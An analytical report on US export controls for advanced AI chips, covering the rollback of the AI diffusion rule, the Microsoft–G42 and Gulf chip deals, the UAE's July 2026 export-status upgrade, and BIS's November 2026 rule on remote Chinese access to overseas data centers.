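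The formal rescission took another 18 months, and until then companies could not be certain that non-enforcement would last. According to Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, in November 2025 to decide whether the May announcement was a rule subject to the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress. BIS sent a draft rule to the White House budget office for review in February 2026 but withdrew it on March 13, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) records.

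The greatest confusion was over an older control. Since November 2023, companies headquartered in China and other arms-embargoed countries had needed a licence for advanced chips wherever they operated. For the most powerful chips, the diffusion rule merged this requirement into a new worldwide one. When BIS stopped enforcing the new requirement, companies asked whether the old one still applied (Holland & Knight, 2026). A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia that wanted H100s could have argued that no enforceable licence requirement remained. The question stayed open for more than a year, until BIS rejected this reading in its guidance of May 31, 2026. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) attributes the guidance to the ambiguity left by the rollback.

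The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the rule on November 19, 2026, and stated that it had never enforced it. The rescission removed several licence exceptions and the control on model weights. BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule and, according to Morrison Foerster, one other part, an exception for private companies that develop, produce or store AI chips for customers outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries. The exception mainly helps the supply chain. A server factory in Mexico, for example, can use it to receive chips for assembly, but a data center cannot use it to train models.

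### The likely effect on host conditions

In the second group, the rule would have overridden host governments' decisions on the size and use of data centers. Vietnam could have approved a site for 200,000 H100s and supplied the electricity, but without a validated operator the project could not have exceeded the country limit, or about twice that limit if the government had reached an arrangement with Washington. A government that wanted a validated operator to train a frontier model on its territory would also have needed permission from BIS, even if the model was for its own public services.

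Some of the security standards could have conflicted directly with host-state law. Operators needed procedures to "address and prevent seizure of chips", and BIS did not exempt seizures ordered by a local court. Excluding job applicants because of their past employers might have breached a host's labour law, and an operator that received a lawful censorship order might have had to choose between obeying it and keeping its status. These conflicts are inferred from the rule's text, and BIS might have resolved them case by case.

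The rule's cybersecurity requirements would mostly have duplicated the host state's law. An approved operator in Poland would have had to manage similar risks under both the EU's NIS2 Directive and FedRAMP High, and produce separate evidence for each. Once BIS dropped its standards, only the host state's would have remained.

Host conditions on AI model safety would have complemented the rule. BIS controlled who could obtain the weights of a powerful model and where they could be stored, but it did not require developers to test a model for dangerous behaviour or report its failures. A host could have required both without contradicting any American condition. The rule also left a gap in physical security in the 18 partner countries. An ordinary buyer there only had to sign the certificate. Unless the buyer stored controlled weights or sought VEU status, the exception imposed no American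 requirements for guards, access logs or staff vetting. If the German or Japanese government wanted those protections, it would have had to require them itself.

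## The chip deals with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

In May 2025, the same week BIS stopped enforcing the AI diffusion rule, President Trump toured Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and announced several large chip deals. Washington negotiated with each government and its leading AI company instead of applying the rule's uniform limits, and did not publish many of the terms. The Emirati case is better documented than the Saudi one. It began with a contract between two companies, and by July 2026 the Emirati company could buy AI chips without a licence.

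### Microsoft's agreement with G42

G42 is an AI and cloud company in Abu Dhabi. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, so the company and the state that regulates it are hard to separate. American officials distrusted G42 because of its business with China. The Chinese company Huawei had supplied it with servers and other data center equipment. Fortune (2023) reported that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, had promised to phase out purchases of Huawei hardware.

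In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The companies also signed what they called an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. According to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, the agreement sets binding standards for cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI, and American lawmakers and national security officials had direct input. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed reviews Microsoft's plans* lists the same four subjects. Neither source gives the obligations under each subject.

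The agreement gave Microsoft the right to audit how G42 used the technology, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. The US government's security requirements for the deal also obliged G42 to cut its ties with Chinese technology firms and engineers, CEPA's *Mideast AI Bonanza Risks Undercutting US Chip Controls* reports. Washington thus left much of the supervision of G42 to Microsoft, which had invested in the company. Microsoft had a reason to be strict, because its export licences depended on Washington's trust, but it also had a reason to avoid finding anything that would ruin its investment.

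CEPA credits this deal with inspiring the AI diffusion rule, which made a similar demand about Chinese equipment.

### The framework of May 2025

In May 2025, the two governments announced a much larger agreement in Abu Dhabi, the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. Its main project is a data center campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. G42 is building it with American technology companies, and the embassy expected the first 500 megawatts to come online in 2026.

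According to press reports cited in Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale*, a preliminary agreement would have let the UAE import 500,000 advanced chips a year, with 20 percent going to G42. Over five years, that would be 2.5 million chips, including 500,000 for G42. The rest were presumably meant mainly for American companies with data centers in the UAE.

In return, the UAE promised investment. The embassy puts the country's total commitment to its partnership with the United States at $1.4 trillion. Emirati companies and funds are to buy American chips for use at home and help finance data centers and energy projects in the United States. Brett McGurk, a former White House official who now works for Cisco, said that Gulf states wanted to "reinvest dollar for dollar" in the American build-out. Cisco is a partner in the Abu Dhabi project, and McGurk was describing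 the Gulf states' intentions rather than a published obligation to match spending.

The public terms on security were even vaguer. The embassy mentions "aligning regulatory standards and security protocols", which suggests that the UAE would adapt its rules to American ones. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* noted at the time that the administration had not disclosed crucial details of the deals and might not have settled them. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* described this as an opportunity, because Washington could still demand concessions and the Gulf states could not get top chips in large numbers anywhere else.

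### The licences to Microsoft and G42

The framework did not authorize any shipments, so exporters still needed licences. Microsoft obtained the first ones of the second Trump administration in September 2025. The company called the safeguards "stringent" in a statement in the Associated Press' *Microsoft to send Nvidia's top AI chips to the UAE* (2025). Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval 'first step' for Emirati access* reports that the shipments nearly tripled Microsoft's computing power in the country. Microsoft had also been one of the few companies to receive licences for the UAE under President Biden, which it attributed largely to its work on cybersecurity and national security requirements.

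G42 had to wait two months longer, until November 19, 2025, when the Commerce Department authorized it to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips and gave the Saudi company Humain an approval of the same size. G42's amount was about a third of the 100,000 chips a year that the preliminary agreement had set aside for it. But a GB300 has more than twice the TPP of an H100, so G42's approval alone exceeded the 49,900 H100 equivalents that the diffusion rule would normally have allowed the whole country over three years.

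The approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, but the department did not list them. It said BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", which suggests that at least some details were still unsettled when the department announced the approvals. The American Security Project, a Washington research organization, urged BIS to clarify the requirements and proposed that companies have to follow US cybersecurity standards and report their security measures. The organization also doubted that BIS could check compliance, because the bureau had lost staff and $20 million of its budget in 2025.

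The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) gave a more favorable assessment. AI chips stay at the top of the market only briefly, so a slow licence can destroy much of the return on a data center, and a clear timetable is valuable to the buyer. The institute also saw the approvals as a model that other countries in the Gulf, East Africa and South Asia could copy. However, the security terms were not public, which made that part of the model hard to copy.

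The UAE's ambassador in Washington confirmed that the first batch of advanced Nvidia chips had reached the country by May 2026, half a year after the approval.

### G42's own monitoring system

G42 itself has given the most detailed public description of its security. In February 2026 it announced an "assurance compute framework" for its American chips. The chips would operate in what G42 calls a Regulated Technology Environment, which it developed under the guidance of the US and UAE governments to comply with "license obligations and U.S. export control requirements". The environment includes access controls, personnel screening, continuous logging and the separation of regulated systems from other systems. Its cybersecurity controls follow principles from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue.

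G42 also plans a "Common Operating Picture", a system that would continuously show where the chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorized. It would use cryptography to track computing work down to individual tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model processes. If the system works, American officials could notice an unauthorized customer without waiting for a half-yearly report. However, G42 has announced only that it intends to build the system, and the embassy describes it as a pilot. Its records would also be only as reliable as G42's control over what goes into them, so outsiders would need a way to check that every cluster is connected.

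*White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (Combs, 2026) quotes Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, who told a congressional committee that the announcement set "a pilot for a potential model on a voluntary basis". The State Department might extend it to other members of Pax Silica, its partnership for securing technology supply chains, which the UAE had joined in January. The Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee objected that G42 could shape the standard to suit its own future chip purchases.

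The word "voluntary" needs qualification. G42 built the secure environment to meet the obligations of licences it needed. It may have volunteered for the tracking system, but it did so while waiting for its first large delivery and hoping for more.

### The rule of July 2026

On July 10, 2026, BIS removed the UAE from country group D:4 and from D:3, which covers concerns about chemical and biological weapons, and added it to A:5 (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026).

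Moving the UAE to Country Group A:5 would by itself have ended the licence requirement for AI chips, because BIS was not enforcing it for most buyers in other A:5 countries. BIS therefore wrote a special requirement for the UAE and exempted named recipients. It also limited the UAE's access to License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), which lets exporters who meet certain conditions and keep records send many sensitive goods to close partners without individual licences.

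| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips without a licence | STA | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | Yes | No | April 6, 2027 |
| Eight US companies and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
| The investment firm MGX | No, but BIS "intends to favorably review" applications | No | – |
| Other companies | No, unless BIS adds them to the list | No, unless BIS adds them | – |

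The eight American companies are Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. They can use STA to bring in equipment such as thermal cameras for guarding their sites. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* corrects some press reports that described chips, satellites and military goods as licence-free for the UAE in general. An Emirati bank that wants its own AI servers still needs a licence. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* notes that MGX is not an approved recipient, despite the promise of favourable treatment.

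The exemption applies only if the company that takes final delivery and every end user are on the list. For example, G42 is building Stargate UAE, a planned 1-gigawatt cluster on the new campus, for OpenAI (G42, 2025). Both companies are on the list, so an exporter can send servers there without a licence. If G42 accepted the same servers on behalf of a state-owned oil company, the exporter would need a licence, because BIS excluded state-owned corporations from the approval for government agencies. But if the oil company only rented computing time from G42 over a network, it would probably not count as an end user, because BIS has long held that cloud computing is not an export.

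BIS published no security standard for the exemption. The Data Center VEU program had required a site-by-site security plan and consent to American inspections, and the July rule requires neither. Under Part 750, licence conditions end once no licence is needed, so the November 2025 conditions on G42's chips probably lapsed in July, at least for as long as G42 stays on the list. Restrictions on certain end uses and end users, such as weapons programs and companies on the Entity List, still apply.

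### The deadline of April 2027

G42 and Core42 have their status for only 270 days. BIS said that if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027, they will have to apply for a new approval. It did not define a US company. The term could depend on where a company is incorporated, where it has its headquarters or who owns it. A Delaware holding company with the same Emirati shareholders might qualify based on incorporation but not ownership.

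The regulation is stricter than the explanation. Under it, the authorization "shall automatically expire" on that date "absent subsequent notice by BIS", with no exception for a company that has become American. G42 would therefore need a notice from BIS to keep the authorization, even with American owners.

If the companies have to apply, the Secretary of Commerce decides within 30 days, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS then has five days to inform the applicant, so G42 would have to apply by about March 2 to be sure of an answer before the deadline. The departments of Defense and Energy, which review ordinary licence applications, have no stated role in this decision. A small group of senior officials can therefore approve a company faster than before, with fewer people able to object.

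G42 has begun to look for American capital. Five days after the rule took effect, the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company was considering selling shares to American investors. In September, according to TNW, Bloomberg reported that executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. Another option was a new company established in the United States. G42 had made no final decision and declined to comment on the talks. It already has American shareholders, including Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake, but they do not control it.

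American ownership would probably make G42 safer from a change of policy than it is now, but G42 would still depend on the same regulator, BIS. TNW argues that American ownership is attractive because it is the only arrangement that G42 would not have to renew, which seems too optimistic. The eight American companies' approvals have no expiry date, but BIS can amend its list at any time, and it withdrew the approvals of Samsung's and SK Hynix's Chinese plants after more than a decade.

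BIS also did not say what would happen to chips already in the country if the approval lapsed. New deliveries would need licences again. G42 might be able to keep running its existing clusters, but moving chips to another company or another use could require permission.

### The administration's reasons and its critics

BIS gave mostly military and commercial reasons for the July rule. The UAE had worked with the United States against Iran for decades and became a Major Defense Partner in 2024. BIS said it also "played a key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American part of the war on Iran that began in February 2026. The UAE was the largest US trading partner in the Middle East and had invested more than $1 trillion in the United States. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) adds that the rule creates revenue for American technology companies.

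BIS also gave some weight to Emirati law. It described the UAE as a regional leader in controlling trade in sensitive goods and said that an American export control officer in the country works with local authorities to prevent diversion. These controls deal with goods crossing the border, so they are less useful against a customer who uses the chips from abroad.

Talal Al Kaissi, the chief executive of Core42, said that upgrading the UAE's export status would strengthen AI security, and he rejected some of the commentary on the upgrade as "inaccurate" (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, had already called the UAE and G42 critical partners in January, according to a company statement carried by PR Newswire (*U.S. AI Advisor Sacks Highlights UAE and G42 as Critical Partners*, 2026).

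The most thorough criticism is by Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*. They argue that companies such as G42 can now buy millions of chips and host the most advanced models without the security conditions that applied to earlier shipments. The old licences had limited remote access from China, and those limits disappeared with the licence requirement. The US government would know less about the data centers and have less legal power to protect model weights there from theft. They write that the UAE appears to have made no new security commitments in exchange, and no visible concessions over its relations with China or Russia. Emirati officials reportedly promised only that Americans would own most of G42.

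Since the August 2026 paper was written, BIS has dealt with part of the remote-access problem in its November rule. The concern about model weights remains, because BIS repealed its control on them at the same time. Whether Washington received little in return depends largely on the ownership promise. If Americans took control of G42, the US government would gain legal power over the whole company, which is more than any licence condition could give it. If G42 only sold a large minority stake, or received an extension without selling anything, the critics would have a much stronger case. The paper also questions whether the UAE can use all its new access soon, because investors are wary while the war continues and G42 has less talent and capacity than the large American cloud companies.

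Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, objected to who would profit from the rule. She called on Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about it and its risks to national security, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). MGX had used a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a company linked to the Trump family, to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

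In an earlier report of their own, the committee's Democrats write that investors associated with Sheikh Tahnoon secretly agreed to pay $500 million for 49 percent of World Liberty Financial four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025. At least $187 million reportedly went to Trump family entities up front. The Democrats list ten later decisions that benefited the UAE, including the G42 approval, and raise the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme. They also cite press reports that American intelligence officials had caught G42 providing technology that China used to improve its missiles.

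Helberg rejected the suggestion of a trade, telling Congress that it assumed the UAE had received technology it could not otherwise have obtained, whereas the administration wanted to export AI chips anyway. He also said that, to the best of his knowledge, G42 had cut its ties with China. The order of events does not prove that the investment influenced the approvals, and TNW notes that nobody has made a finding of improper conduct. But the payments make it harder to treat the approvals as evidence that G42 met a demanding security test, particularly when its terms are secret.

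### Saudi Arabia: Humain and the draft AI hub law

Saudi Arabia set up its state-backed AI company, Humain, in May 2025, just before Trump's visit. That November, the Commerce Department approved the same quantity of chips for Humain as for G42 and described the two companies' duties in the same general terms. G42 had by then spent two years removing Chinese equipment and working under Microsoft's supervision, while Humain was six months old. Either BIS relied on its conditions more than on a company's record, or it wanted to treat the two rival states alike.

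The positions of the UAE and Saudi Arabia have diverged since July 2026. Saudi Arabia is still in group D:4, so advanced chips bound for it generally need a licence. Humain is not on any list like the Emirati one, so it needs new licences for purchases beyond its existing approval, with whatever conditions BIS attaches. Leber and colleagues expect the Saudi government to ask for the same arrangement as the UAE. Saudi Arabia does not have the UAE's military record in the recent war, which BIS gave as a reason for the Emirati upgrade, but it could offer comparable amounts of money.

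In April 2025 Saudi Arabia's communications regulator also published a draft Global AI Hub Law for consultation. The draft would let foreign governments and companies keep data in Saudi data centers under foreign law, an idea often called a "data embassy". It provides for three kinds of hub. A foreign government could run its own facility under an agreement with the kingdom. A private operator could run a facility under the foreign state's law. An ordinary Saudi data center could serve customers whose data remained subject to the law of a designated foreign country. It is unclear whether the kingdom has since adopted the law.

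Most host conditions add duties for the operator, but this one would mainly reduce the host's power. Saudi Arabia has a commercial reason for it, because a foreign bank or ministry may not want Saudi courts to have access to its files. Under the draft, the United States would keep its authority over the chips, and the operator would still be bound by the terms of a US licence.

If a Saudi data center operated under foreign law, a third government could become involved. Suppose a European ministry stored confidential records in a Saudi hub that used chips supplied under a US licence. A reporting condition in the licence could conflict with the ministry's home law. The Saudi government could normally try to resolve such a conflict through its own law, but here it would have agreed not to intervene. If the facility had embassy-like protection, the foreign government might also refuse to admit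 American inspectors. If the foreign law were American, it would conflict little with the licence conditions, and the two might even reinforce each other.

These are inferences. A licence could prevent the problem by excluding such customers or requiring them to consent to reporting. An operator planning a hub would be wise to settle this with BIS before signing tenants.

### What the hosts asked for and what they accepted

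The UAE wanted large data centers on its own territory, American companies to use them, and a guaranteed share of chips for its own company, G42. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi's G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* (2025) reported that G42 was negotiating with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI over computing capacity, and hoped to buy chips from AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm as well as Nvidia. Those three suppliers are also American, so buying from them would reduce G42's dependence on Nvidia but not on the US government.

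According to the Senate Democrats, the UAE had also long lobbied for faster approval of its investments in the United States, and the Treasury Department announced a pilot program for this in May 2025. AGSI, a research institute on the Gulf, expected the program to help the region's sovereign wealth funds.

The UAE accepted the removal of Chinese equipment, an American company's right to audit its national champion, monitoring of its chips and possibly the sale of a majority stake in that champion to foreigners. No published Emirati demand limited what American officials could inspect or learn. Saudi Arabia likewise sought capacity and investment, and accepted security and reporting duties for Humain. Its draft hub law would transfer some jurisdiction from the kingdom to foreign governments.

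G42's known security rules mainly implement US conditions. The company built its secure environment to satisfy US licences and modelled it on US standards. The assurance agreement may go further on data protection and responsible AI, which export licences usually don't cover, but without its detailed terms it is impossible to tell whether these parts add much. The monitoring system is also meant to detect violations of Emirati law, which makes it useful to the host state. Even so, Emirati regulators would be checking a company whose chairman is one of the most powerful officials in their government, so outside supervision matters more than it would for an ordinary private operator.

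Until July 2026, G42 needed licences, and these arrangements helped it meet conditions that BIS could enforce. Now that G42 can receive chips without a licence, they may be the main security measures that still cover its data centers, and no published US rule requires it to keep them. G42 would take a risk by dropping them before the April 2027 deadline, because BIS considers an applicant's "compliance capabilities and track record" in decisions about STA, which go through the same process, and would probably do so for chips. The deadline gives Washington back some of the leverage that it gave up with the licence conditions. If BIS extends the approval without an expiry date or new terms, Washington will lose most of that leverage, and the UAE would have to write the security measures into its own law to make them binding on G42 and its successors.

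## The US rules of 2026 on foreign data centers and their remote customers

The Gulf deals set terms for a few companies in two countries. Elsewhere, companies had no lasting US rule to plan around after BIS stopped enforcing the AI diffusion rule in May 2025. During 2026 the US government considered a worldwide licence system and dropped it, then confirmed that an older control on Chinese-owned companies abroad still applied. In November it restricted chip supplies to five countries where it saw a high risk of diversion, and to data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Of these measures, only the abandoned licence system is known to have offered host governments a formal role.

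### The draft of March 2026

In early March 2026, news organizations reported that the administration was drafting a rule that would again have required a licence to export AI chips anywhere in the world. The reported requirements would have grown with the size of the order. Orders of up to 1,000 chips would have received simplified treatment, and larger ones would have needed advance approval. For orders of 200,000 or more, the US government could also have asked for investment in the United States, security assurances and possibly inspections.

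Below 200,000 chips, the obligations would have fallen mainly on the exporter and the buyer. Above that number, the host government would also have had to take part, because a company cannot promise how a state will police its territory or whether it will admit foreign officials. The required investment could have come from the government or from companies. In the UAE, which had already made a similar deal with Washington, it came from both. A country without a large sovereign wealth fund would probably have found the investment the hardest term to meet, even if its data centers were secure.

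Few hosts would have reached the top level soon. Each Nvidia GB300 chip draws nearly 2 kilowatts, including its share of the rack's other equipment, so 200,000 of them need almost 400 megawatts, about 40 percent of the capacity planned for Stargate UAE.

On March 13, about a week after the reports, BIS withdrew a draft rule from White House review, probably the same one the reports described. No host government had to decide whether to accept the draft's terms. BIS's summary of the November rule mentions no investment requirement and no assurances from hosts.

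### The guidance of May 31

On May 31, BIS addressed the narrower problem of Chinese companies buying chips for data centers outside China. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the November 2023 licence requirement for companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country remained in force after the suspension of the AI diffusion rule. The requirement also applies to companies headquartered elsewhere if their ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places.

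This test does not depend on how the host state classifies a company's nationality. An exporter needs a US licence to send an H100 to a company registered in Kuala Lumpur if its ultimate parent is in Shenzhen, even if Malaysia treats the company as Malaysian.

Because BIS presented the guidance as a clarification, an exporter that had shipped to such a company without a licence in the previous year might already have broken the law. The guidance ends by referring exporters to the procedure for voluntary self-disclosure. Operators of data centers that received the chips risked breaching General Prohibition 10 if they knowingly kept using them. This risk probably explains why BIS let bona fide operators continue the "ongoing use, storage, disposal, or servicing" of their chips until further notice. Some might otherwise have had to shut down working clusters.

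In June, BIS confirmed in *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that the guidance also covered servers and other products containing top-category chips, including those it lists under a different heading because of their encryption.

The guidance restricted who could possess the chips. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Johor could not buy 1,000 H100s without a licence, but it could still rent access to them from a Malaysian company.

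### Why renting was legal

The rental route was open because the BIS opinions of 2009 and 2014 treated the sale of computing power over a network as outside the EAR. A cloud customer sends data to the chip and gets results back, but the chip stays where it is, so no hardware is exported. BIS took a similar view of software on American servers, as Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Letting a foreigner run the software remotely was not an export if the foreigner could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

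BIS had since restricted remote customers only through conditions on particular licences and approvals. An operator not bound by such a condition could rent its chips to anyone not under US sanctions or end-use controls.

The interim final rule of November 19, 2026, narrows the 2009 position. Under the new section 744.24, renting out a chip is still not an export in itself, but anyone who ships or transfers a chip needs a licence if they know that a data center will use it to sell a large amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. This lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) control the rental through the hardware, over which it already has jurisdiction. BIS calls this "a logical extension of existing controls", but an operator may now need American permission for a contract with a customer who never receives American goods.

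### How the remote-access control works

The control applies worldwide, including in countries such as Britain and Japan, where most buyers need no licence for the chips themselves. It covers the advanced chips and servers listed under 3A090 and 4A090, and related products, software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately. According to Morrison Foerster, a foreign manufacturer cannot avoid the control by building a few US-origin chips into a much more expensive foreign product. The usual exemption for products with a small share of American content does not apply if the manufacturer knows about the prohibited use.

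An exporter needs a licence if it has "knowledge", at the time of the transaction, that the chips will be used for this purpose. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so an exporter cannot protect itself by declining to ask. BIS expects data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control from the countries concerned. That investigation is broader than the licence test, which depends only on where the customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered. A Singaporean start-up with a Chinese minority shareholder would therefore deserve closer investigation, even though its computing might need no licence.

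The control also covers indirect access. If a Thai operator rents chips to a reseller in Singapore, and the reseller rents them to a company in Beijing, the exporter may need a licence for the chips in Thailand.

The requirement starts when the computing power exceeds an aggregate TPP of 12 million, or about 758 H100s. Newer chips reach the threshold much sooner. Nvidia gives each chip in its GB300 racks a speed of about 15,000 trillion operations per second at 4 bits, without the technique that skips zeros. This corresponds to a TPP of 15,000 × 4 = 60,000, so

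12,000,000 ÷ 60,000 = 200 chips

which is fewer than three racks of 72. Because BIS fixed the threshold in TPP, the number of chips will keep falling as each chip becomes faster.

BIS wrote that it wanted to keep companies in countries of concern from training and running advanced models on American chips. The threshold is low for preventing training, because 758 H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the amount at which the AI diffusion rule began to control a model. The threshold is easier to justify for preventing companies from running models, since a few hundred chips can answer questions for many users at once. A low threshold also makes it harder for a Chinese company to assemble a large total from small contracts.

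The operator must add up computing power across "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. Suppose an operator rents a Chinese company 400 H100s in Johor and another 400 on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam. Each site is well below the threshold, but if the two work as one system, the operator must count their combined TPP of about 12.7 million. Neither host government would see the total from its own records. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest.

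BIS refers to "an entity" in one part of the rule's introduction and to "companies" in another, so it is unclear whether ten Chinese customers with 100 H100s each count together toward the threshold. A cautious operator would add them up. The threshold also seems to apply to each operator's linked sites rather than to the customer's total. If so, a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of three unconnected operators and stay below it. Training one model across separate sites would be slow, but the company could easily use them to run finished models.

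BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose videos or products for an app's users, because they do not pose the same threat. A Chinese shopping company can therefore rent thousands of H100s in Malaysia to rank its products, but it may need a licence to train a language model on them. Because the chips are the same, the operator has to find out how its customer is using them. It might have to monitor workloads, and a customer with trade secrets or a host state with strict confidentiality laws could object. In Europe, this conflict involves the EU's data protection rules.

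BIS will review licence applications case by case. That is more favorable than a presumption of denial, but it gives an operator little basis for predicting the decision.

### Data centers that already have Chinese customers

A data center that received its chips lawfully may need a licence if it later signs a Chinese customer, because a change of end use counts as an in-country transfer. The data center's owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, must then obtain the licence, even if they had no part in the original export.

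Data centers that were already providing this much computing before the rule appeared have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence to continue the service or "face future export restrictions". Applying by then is not enough, and because BIS can take 90 days or more to decide, even an operator that applied on the first day could reach the deadline without an answer.

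The public can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027, four weeks before the deadline. BIS is unlikely to consider the comments and publish changes in that time, so operators will probably have to comply with the original version. Goods already on their way when the rule took effect have a separate 30-day grace period, subject to conditions.

The warning about future restrictions suggests that BIS intends, at least at first, to rely on operators' need for more chips. It may also reflect doubts about how far BIS can apply its rules retroactively. Operators signed their contracts when two official opinions treated selling computing power as outside the EAR. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legal status of these earlier arrangements "significant but contestable".

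A host state's contract law could make the deadline harder to meet. If an operator in Singapore has promised a Chinese customer three years of computing, the customer might sue when the operator cuts it off. Many commercial contracts excuse a company that cannot perform because of export controls, but a local court would decide whether the clause covered a foreign rule that put only the operator's future supplies at risk. The US rule could therefore force the operator to break a contract that was lawful under the host's own rules, and to pay damages for doing so. This is an inference, since the deadline has not yet passed.

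### The licence requirement for five more countries

The rule also determines which countries chips can't be exported to without a licence. BIS removed the diffusion rule's worldwide licence requirement and restored the earlier one for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. This changed the text more than the practice, because BIS had ignored the worldwide requirement while continuing to require licences for countries such as Saudi Arabia. In practice, the rule expanded the licence requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where most buyers had not needed a licence.

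BIS explained that these countries "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Fulcrum's *The US-China AI Chip War* says that Washington was already preparing a licence requirement for Malaysia and Thailand by July 2025, as data center investment surged. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) says that US officials also suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting Nvidia chips. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

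The requirement in the five countries does not apply to buyers that are headquartered in the United States or whose ultimate parent is. According to Stan, this exclusion depends on monthly reports. Morrison Foerster specifies that the exporter, reexporter or transferor must file them, so an American data center operator may depend on its server supplier to keep the exclusion valid. BIS has published instructions for these reports and warns that they may change.

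The exclusion does not cover the D groups or the control on remote customers. An American company can therefore buy chips for Johor without a licence but normally needs one for Riyadh. It needs a licence in either place if it plans to rent a large cluster to a Chinese company. The following cases assume that no other restriction or special approval applies.

| Buyer and location | Remote customers | Licence needed for a shipment of H100s? |
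|---|---|---|
| British company in London | No Chinese customers | No |
| British company in London | A Chinese AI company renting 1,000 H100s | Yes, because of the customer |
| US company in Johor | No Chinese customers | No, if the required reports are filed |
| US company in Johor | A Chinese AI company renting 1,000 H100s | Yes, because of the customer |
| Malaysian company in Johor | Any | Yes, because of the destination |
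| US company in Riyadh | Any | Yes, because of the destination |
| Chinese company's subsidiary in London | Any | Yes, because of the parent company |

The five-country requirement favors American operators over local ones. A Malaysian cloud provider must wait for a licence and accept its conditions, while an American competitor in Malaysia can order the same servers and start sooner. Malaysian property companies that only lease buildings to American cloud providers may lose little, because their tenants buy the chips. The UAE negotiated an exemption for G42, which can receive chips without a licence until April 2027. BIS's summary of the rule lists no equivalent exemption for any company from the five countries.

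Companies cannot easily avoid the requirement by designing chips at home. Under an existing rule, chip factories and packaging companies must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data center chips unless they can show otherwise. BIS reduced the ways to overcome that presumption when the designer is in a place where a licence is required. A Malaysian designer that sends its plans to a factory in Taiwan may now find it harder to get the finished chips back.

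### Whether a host's own controls earn any credit

The diffusion rule offered a host government a larger chip allowance in return for assurances, and the 2024 program for pre-approved data centers took the host's export controls into account. BIS's summary of the November rule includes neither provision. The five-country exclusion depends on where a company has its headquarters, and the remote-access control depends on the customer. Regular inspections by the host or strict host export laws do not exempt a data center from either.

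BIS does describe what could happen to a lax host. The Commerce Department will monitor for "countries that tolerate evasion" and may respond with:

- import restrictions
- new licence requirements for chips
- a lower status in the US export control system
- sanctions on the people and companies involved, including Entity List designations

Governments have a reason to adopt effective controls, which make these penalties less likely. But the benefit is hard to plan for, because BIS did not define "tolerate" in its summary and gave no criteria for removing any of the five countries from the list. Malaysia had required permits for sending advanced US chips onward since July 2025, and the US still put it on the list. BIS may have thought the permits too weak or too new, or it may have given them little weight.

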